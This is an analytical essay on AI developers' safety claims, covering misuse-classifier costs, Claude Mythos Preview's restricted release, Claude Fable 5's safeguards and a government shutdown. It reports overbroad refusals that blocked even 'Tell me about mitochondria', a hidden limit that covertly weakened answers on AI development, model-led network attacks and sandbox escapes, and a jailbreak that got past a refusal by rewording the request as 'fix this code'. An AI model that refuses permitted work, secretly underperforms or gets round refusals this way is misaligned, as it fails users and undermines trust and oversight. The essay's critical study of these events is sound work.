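In the June card, Anthropic stated that it thinks Mythos 5 can help, which goes further than anything it wrote about Opus 4. A year earlier, it had only been unable to rule this out. The newer claim also concerns different people, well-resourced groups that can hire biologists and buy equipment, so a trial of beginners can neither confirm nor refute it. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

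There is little outside confirmation of Anthropic's judgement about weapons. In the card's summary, Anthropic cited testing by METR to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but it cited no outside check on weapons. Customers cannot test that judgement either, because it describes the model without its safeguards. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work almost a year before Anthropic released any of these models.

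The differences between the cards count a little against the marketing reading. Anthropic judged the uplift from Sonnet 5 to be limited. It placed Opus 5 below CB-2 and, in the same summary, did not describe it as a help to well-resourced attackers. A company that exaggerated danger to sell every product would have had reason to write more alarming cards for both. But the most capable model did receive the most alarming judgement, as one would expect whether the company was measuring danger or advertising ability.

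### What misuse classifiers cost

Classifiers require extra computing and cause some harmless requests to be refused. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured both effects for an early version of Anthropic's system. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users.

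Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the early version. Their replacement screens every conversation with a check that takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. In a trial run on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations, or one in 2,000. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1%. The refusal figures for the two versions are not quite comparable, since the earlier one is an increase in refusals and the newer one is the share of traffic flagged, but the improvement is clearly large. All these figures come from Anthropic's own traffic, which outsiders cannot inspect.

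OpenAI's first classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model then classifies the content as dangerous or safe. OpenAI reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this sometimes meant blocking safe uses.

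Almost a quarter more computing on every answer would be a serious expense, and a company that issued warnings only for publicity would have little reason to accept it. Anthropic's actual expense in 2025 is uncertain, because 23.7% was the figure for a research version and the company described the cost of the Opus 4 system only as "moderate". At 1%, the expense is too small to reveal much about motives, so cheaper classifiers, though better for everyone, are weaker evidence that the developer believes its own warning.

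The average flag rate understates the effect on users who ask about biology. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the flags fall among them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifier flags 5% of biology conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned exemptions for vetted organisations, which help an established laboratory more than a student. When Anthropic put broader safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called them "still stricter than would be ideal".

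### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Like OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text, misuse classifiers raise mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and its classifier blocks 90% of dangerous conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones. The share of blocked conversations that are harmless depends on how many conversations are dangerous.

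| Dangerous conversations a day | Dangerous ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 36% |

If a fraction *b* of conversations are dangerous, and the classifier blocks a fraction *t* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the harmless share of all blocks is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]. With the rates above, half the blocks would be correct only if about one conversation in 1,800 came from someone seeking a weapon. The true figure is almost certainly far lower. Even if the classifier blocked only a tenth as many harmless conversations, with ten dangerous conversations a day it would block 500 harmless ones and nine dangerous ones, so 98% of blocks would still be mistakes.

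An honest developer and a cynical one would get the same proportion of mistaken blocks, so a high proportion is no evidence of a hidden motive. People understandably take it as evidence, because nearly everyone who is blocked knows that their own request was innocent and can post it online for others to judge. The few people with bad intentions will not complain in public, and the developer cannot publish their requests without spreading the hazardous details. Whether it is worth blocking 5,000 harmless conversations to stop nine dangerous ones depends mainly on how much the model would have helped those nine people, which is what outsiders are least able to check.

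## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It offered the model to about fifty organisations and withheld it from everyone else. This is Anthropic's best-known restriction, and it depended on a claim about software flaws, which outsiders can check far more easily than a claim about biological weapons. Once a program's developers have fixed a flaw, whoever found it can publish the details, and any competent programmer can see whether it was real.

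### What Anthropic announced

In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's developers don't know about. These included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

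Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million they received.

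Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, so defenders needed a head start on fixing their software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but its "eventual goal" was to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try those safeguards on a less capable model.

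Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision "largely" to these hacking abilities. A footnote adds that the company's safety framework did not require the restriction. Going beyond its own rules counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also means that outsiders had no published threshold for checking the decision.

### Counting the vulnerabilities

Sceptics quickly questioned the word "thousands". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. A scanner that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them false, mostly wastes programmers' time. Gary Marcus recommended Khlaaf's thread to his readers in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer,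 who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, reported that the cybersecurity section of the system card contained neither a count of zero-days nor a list of confirmed ones.

The count appeared in a separate technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. The team projected from this sample that the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized the small size of the sample.

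Carlini and colleagues addressed false positives. They had looked mainly for memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, and a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had reported in the Firefox browser were real. The team also conceded that some claims were hard to verify, because over 99% of the new flaws remained unpatched and it could not describe them. As a partial remedy, it published hashes, short codes computed from the unpublished reports. When a report comes out, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This stops a company from inventing findings afterwards, but it doesn't show that a finding is serious.

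Anthropic published the missing rate six weeks later, in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those.

| Reviewers' verdict on findings the model rated high or critical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
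| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

This largely answers Khlaaf's objection, since nine in ten findings were real. The severity ratings were less reliable. In April, reviewers had agreed with the model's ratings on almost nine in ten of the first 198 reports, but by May they had downgraded or rejected more than a third of its most serious findings. The first reports were probably an easier set. Even at the May rate, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, so the claim of "thousands" would still be correct.

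Software maintainers judged the model's findings more harshly than the reviewers did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Garrity doubts the reported accuracy partly because withdrawals outnumber fixes. That comparison is a little unfair, because maintainers had not yet confirmed fixes for another 2,096 reported flaws, which could still be real. But he is right that the figures don't match. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, also complained about the May data in *Anthropic's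 Project Glasswing Update*, writing that the company withheld the details and was in effect saying "trust us".

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl that someone with access to Mythos ran for him. The scan reported five vulnerabilities. According to Garrity's summary, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, quoted Stenberg's conclusion that there was "no evidence" that the setup found more advanced issues than earlier tools had. Five findings in one project are too few to establish an error rate, and Stenberg had already scanned curl with several other AI tools, so the easier flaws were probably gone. But a great leap in ability should also be most visible in a program that has already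 been searched thoroughly.

### Easier targets and smaller models

Marcus raised three other doubts the day after the announcement, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. One was that Anthropic had made the job easier by turning off sandboxing, which keeps a hijacked program from reaching the rest of the computer.

The doubt applies to Anthropic's most striking comparison. Given known flaws in Firefox, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The system card describes a version of this test that used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the model had not found 181 separate ways to take over someone's computer. However, Carlini and colleagues reported a different browser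 exploit that chained four flaws together and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Outside testers cited in the system card found that the model was very good at escaping badly configured sandboxes but discovered no new way out of an up-to-date one with proper settings.

Marcus also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. AISLE, a security company, had tested this with two of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed. It gave eight models the relevant code, and all eight identified the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, according to the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* AISLE argued that a cheap model can do much of the analysis if other software first narrows the search, and it later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way.

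Semgrep, another security company, rightly replied in *Mythos* that finding an already announced flaw proves little unless the tester also reports how often the method raises false alarms on sound code. Semgrep also thought that the model's biggest advance was in writing exploits, which AISLE's identification test did not measure. Anthropic has since put more weight on this ability too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, called it one of the primary reasons for the limited release. AISLE's result therefore weakens the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws more than the claim that Mythos was unusually good at turning them into attacks.

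Marcus still doubted that the model was more than incrementally better than its predecessors. The writer Cal Newport went further in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, where he suggested that Mythos might be Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of tests. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Organisations that used it mostly disagree. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tried it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward". Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, which draws on more than 500 hours of testing, credits a combination of the model, purpose-built tools and expert supervision.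 That fits AISLE's point about the surrounding software.

These companies had early access to a sought-after product, and some of them are security vendors. In *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that security vendors and security executives have a rational incentive to point out how bad a new development could be. He added that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same".

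### The simulated network attack

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any expert-level challenge before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that several rivals did about as well on simpler challenges.

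A real attack requires many such steps in a row. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. In May it published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

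| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | None reported |

The April result confirms that the model could carry out a long attack without human help, at least against a small, poorly defended network it already had access to. No earlier model had managed this, so Newport's description of it as a retuned Opus 4.6 looks wrong, at least for hacking. But three successes in ten attempts give only a rough measure, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

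AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had few defensive tools and no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but he still thought the model was "a big deal".

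AISI also did not check Anthropic's list of zero-days. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the evaluation as support for the claim that Mythos is exceptionally effective at identifying vulnerabilities. The evaluation supports that general claim, but it used a simulated network, which contains weaknesses that its designers put there. The evidence that Mythos could find unknown flaws in real software comes from the reviewers, the maintainers and companies such as Mozilla.

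### A rival within weeks

By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The newer Mythos succeeded six times to GPT-5.5's three, but that gap is not strong evidence of a lead on this test. If the two models were equally able, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos's three completions of Cooling Tower are a clearer sign that it was ahead.

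OpenAI's result makes Anthropic's account of Mythos more believable. AISI ran the same simulation on both models, so the score did not depend on tests that Anthropic had chosen. Carlini and colleagues had written that Anthropic never trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, other leading developers should have reached it soon, as OpenAI did. The result also gives some support to Marcus, who had doubted that Mythos was far ahead of every other model.

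The same result weakens the case for withholding. Restricting one model protects people only while attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. AISI's simulation did not measure who could use GPT-5.5 for hacking or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it does not show how much GPT-5.5 reduced that protection. Tom's Hardware noted in April that OpenAI also planned a restricted rollout for a similar tool, and Google held back Gemini 4 Argon in September. These companies may have shared Anthropic's worry or may have noticed the publicity, so their restrictions alone are weak evidence about motives.

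Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would spread, and claimed only to be giving defenders a head start. The value of a head start depends on how many flaws people fix before it ends, and open-source maintainers could make only partial use of this one. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high-severity or critical flaws to them, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Companies with paid engineers could move faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. A security practitioner quoted in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) thought organisations' capacity to check and process so many findings was a bigger problem than the model's skill at finding flaws.

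### "Scare, hype, release"

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused the company of "running literally the same play for seven years: scare, hype", and eventually release. He pointed out that Anthropic founders had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. His first reaction, in April, had been milder: he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and passed on a friend's remark that nobody could separate real concern from marketing without government oversight.

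Anthropic did follow this pattern, but a sincere developer would also warn of a danger, work on safeguards and release the model when they were ready. Anthropic had described this plan in April, so the June release was not a change of mind. The sequence would count against the company if the safeguards turned out to be token. Anthropic has also kept a restricted line for approved users, and it still warns on the *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks".

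People who compare Mythos with GPT-2 also overlook a difference in the danger. The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted out of general caution because it did not know what its model would do, whereas Anthropic feared specifically that anyone with a credit card could obtain working attacks on almost all important software. A delay could give people time to fix that software, which is not possible with fake text.

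A press account, summarised by OODA Loop in *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, gives a little evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed before the announcement. It says Carlini tried the model one evening in February during a wedding in Bali and was staggered by what it could do. The story makes it less likely that the testers were cynical. But it comes from inside the company, and managers could have shared the alarm and still seen that alarm could be commercially useful.

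### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The announcement drew enormous publicity. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that many outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat all such launch documents as advertising, written mainly to attract customers and investors. Khlaaf had made a wider charge before Mythos, when Anthropic loosened its safety framework. She said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, in comments the AI Now Institute republished as *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. Investors would also have paid more for a company that simply had the best model, so the rise doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

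Glasswing also gave Anthropic a close relationship with some of the world's largest buyers of software. They learned to depend on a product that their smaller competitors could not get, and they would pay for it once their credits ran out. This is the stronger argument for a commercial motive, because it holds even if the danger was real. In Anthropic's defence, a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it, so starting with the organisations that maintain such software made sense. Open-source maintainers could also apply for access. But a neutral body could have chosen the participants and served the same purpose with less benefit to Anthropic. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but in October it was still running admissions itself, through a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

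The costs are harder to measure. The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's own prices, and the computing presumably cost the company less. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, and outsiders cannot say how much revenue it lost. But withholding a model from customers costs a developer far less than stopping work if it can still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic kept using Mythos, as its staff had since 24 February. Those who answered an internal survey estimated an average productivity gain of roughly fourfold, though the company thought its overall research had sped up by much less.

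AISI's results make it plausible that Anthropic gave up part of its lead with Mythos, as Amodei claims. In April, Mythos was the only model AISI had tested that could finish its simulated attack. By May a competitor's model could too, so Anthropic spent at least part of a short lead selling to only about fifty organisations. A company interested only in sales would have had a strong reason to sell to everyone during those weeks, unless it expected the restriction to attract more business than it turned away.

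## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: broad blocking and a hidden limit

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model from the class it had withheld from general sale in April. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet applied to a model. Two of Fable 5's restrictions caused an outcry. Anthropic openly sent questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, and it made Fable 5 worse at helping people build frontier AI models without telling them. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that took the model offline.

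### Sending questions to a weaker model

Anthropic described the visible restriction in its launch post. When a misuse classifier detected a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Developers who connected their own programs to Fable 5 had the request blocked and were told why, unless they had set up another model to take over. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to study attacks, a change it said carried "real costs" with customers.

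Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

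Anthropic reported another test in the system card. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the generalists produced better plans than all three specialists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that interpretation, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if all six teams were equally good. But six teams are too few to establish it, because a test this small could easily miss a moderate advantage for the specialists.

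These tests support caution about advanced biology, but users soon found that the classifiers also blocked basic biology questions. One user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told the newspaper that the model would not answer anything he typed, even "hello". "I can't even say the word 'cancer'", he said. He suspected that his chat history, which included biological topics, had triggered the classifiers.

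A rate below 5% can still affect many users because people use a chatbot repeatedly. If 5% of sessions triggered the switch at random, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of encountering it at least once. As with the earlier classifiers, the average also understates the effect on specialists, and a biologist might encounter the switch in almost every session. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

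Blocking on this scale damages trust because the mistakes are easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a description of mitochondria would not help a weapons programme, even though few people can judge whether a model would. A user who sees such a block may reasonably wonder whether the developer knows what is dangerous. Unutmaz's deeper objection was that one company could decide which questions people may ask. He called this a "nightmare scenario", and better classifiers would not prevent it.

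Anthropic had expected complaints. It wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and later explained that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. The broad blocks therefore reflected the company's wish to launch quickly as well as its fear of misuse. Just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

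### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed the second restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" but did not mention this one. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but Willison (2026) preserved it in a blog post. The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the large language models behind products such as Claude. The paragraph's examples were building pretraining pipelines, setting up the large computer networks that train models, and designing AI chips.

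When Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, the model still answered, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the prompt before the model read it; adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction; or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". It also wrote, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

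Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the limit would matter to those organisations, but it could be a serious obstacle for a competitor even if almost nobody else noticed it. If the affected organisations produced 1% of all traffic, the limit would affect about 3% of their use, and if they produced only 0.1%, about 30%.

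In its defence, Anthropic argued that a model able to speed up AI research is risky even if nobody uses it to build a weapon. If each model helps developers build the next one faster, they have less time to test it and work out how to control it. In the system card, Anthropic said it was particularly worried about speeding up other developers whose models posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

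The same card gives this argument only modest support. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and it saw no sustained doubling in the speed of the company's progress due to AI. METR's tests were consistent with that judgement. Anthropic was therefore acting as a precaution, much as it had over biological weapons in 2025. Doubling is a high threshold, though, and a smaller speedup could still matter if every leading developer had it.

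Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that losing access to the best tools for his work "in an under the table fashion is appalling". According to Futurism, the AI research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Anthropic's filters were already affecting its work on inference, the running of finished models. Anthropic's examples had mostly concerned building new models, so the filters may have caught more than the company intended, but outsiders could not check whether the hidden limit was the cause.

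Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, told the Wall Street Journal that this was one of the first times an AI company's guardrail had met with "uniform disdain". He thought much of the anger was justified. The reaction was unusual because researchers who want open models and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic both objected, though the two groups disagree about most restrictions. People who praised Fable 5 that week, such as Karpathy and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, praised its abilities.

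A hidden limit makes every answer in the affected field less trustworthy. When a researcher gets poor advice about training a model, normally either the idea was bad or the model made a mistake. With Fable 5, Anthropic might also have weakened the answer on purpose. Nobody could rule this out, because users outside the affected 0.1% of organisations could not know they were outside it. Independent testers could not tell whether a low score on AI research tasks reflected the limit or the model's ability. Secrecy also prevented users from reporting false positives, and developers normally learn from such reports that a classifier is too broad.

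The secrecy was more awkward because Anthropic considers in its system card the possibility that a misaligned Claude would undermine research inside other AI companies. To a customer, such sabotage would look like unexplained bad help with AI research. By deliberately giving the same kind of bad help, Anthropic would have made real sabotage harder for customers to recognise.

Anthropic published the policy in a system card, which counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted to sabotage its rivals would have done better to keep quiet. But users cannot learn from a system card whether the policy has affected a particular answer, and most never read system cards.

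### The developer's own exemption

The limit did not apply to Anthropic's own researchers. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued that this made it the opposite of a safety measure. He said the leading laboratory would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, said it felt as though Anthropic was saying "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

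Howard's objection is strong if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because the company with the best model can probably do the most to speed it up. Anthropic has a better reply if the danger is developers with weaker safeguards, which was its narrower worry. If one developer is more careful than the others, a limit that preserves its lead could make everyone safer. But then the limit should depend on how careful each developer is. Anthropic applied it by subject, so a rival with equally good safeguards would have got the same weakened answers. In the launch post, Anthropic promised special access for vetted cybersecurity organisations and biologists, but nothing similar for AI developers. It had also made itself the judge of which developers were careful enough, while competing with them.

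Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, worried that the episode would hurt the case for AI safety. Goldman reported that he called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it gave far more credibility to the claim that laboratories had hyped AI safety as an excuse for behaving like monopolists.

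Ball's argument does not depend on Anthropic's intentions. Critics had long claimed that developers talk about danger to hold back competitors. People who took the danger seriously could reply that this was speculation, since a developer gains no obvious advantage over its rivals by blocking questions about viruses. The Fable 5 limit gave the critics a concrete example, because a developer had cited safety and then secretly made its product worse for people doing the same kind of work it does. Even a reader who believed Anthropic's explanation would have to admit that a company seeking a monopoly might have done the same. The doubt then spreads to measures with no such commercial benefit, because the public hears the same companies call all of them safety.

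Ball commented within hours of the launch and could not have measured this damage, but Lambert's reaction is an example of it. Lambert wrote that the limit showed Anthropic to be "anti-science" and therefore "anti-safety".

Anthropic's own documents offer some support for a commercial motive. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company justified the limit partly as a way to enforce this ban. A heading in the revised system card calls the original version of the limit "competitive use safeguards", though that may only be a label taken from the terms of service. Most companies refuse to help competitors, and Anthropic could have blocked such requests openly on commercial grounds. Doing so would probably have annoyed fewer people who care about safety, because Anthropic would not have been asking them to accept a commercial advantage as a protection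 against catastrophe.

Anthropic's motive remains uncertain, but it could have addressed the danger it described in ways that were less convenient for itself. It could have shown users when the limit applied, exempted developers who met a published safety standard, or accepted an equivalent limit on its own research, but it did none of these.

### The apology and the corrections

The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would stop hiding the limit. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson said. Requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests about biology. By 11 June the company had rewritten the system card and recorded the change in its list of revisions.

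Willison (2026) reproduced the company's fuller explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until the notice disappears. To prevent this, the developer has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time, and block a wider range of requests. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and launch sooner "with very few false positives". This is a coherent technical reason for secrecy and makes the hidden limit look less sinister, but it also means Anthropic had again chosen the option that let it release the model earlier. The spokesperson warned that users might now see more false positives.

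The visible notices addressed the complaint about secrecy, but Anthropic's staff were still exempt and could use the full model for work that outsiders could not. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals entirely.

The blocks on biology lasted longer. On 7 August Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise classifier, which in the company's tests cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic expected far fewer interruptions for users asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology.

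Anthropic was also franker about the launch in this announcement. In June it had written that "most" requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model. In August it wrote that it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". The August change helped people with basic questions, such as one about mitochondria, more than it helped researchers like Unutmaz, because Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

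An 85% reduction within two months suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary, at least by Anthropic's later standards. It does not show that the company exaggerated the danger, because Anthropic had said from the start that the safeguards were too strict and that it would narrow them. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company did not announce what share of dangerous requests the new classifier catches.

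### Offline for 18 days

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The legal order was an export control from the Department of Commerce, issued in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, though some news reports called it a White House directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Senior officials across the administration had pressed Anthropic beforehand. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* summarises a Politico account of a "frantic 24-hour effort" to persuade the company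 to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On a call that Friday, Amodei defended the safeguards and argued that the problem was narrow.

The problem was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. News organisations reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the administration. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

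The government did not give Anthropic a detailed reason in its letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris said this "should never have triggered an export control".

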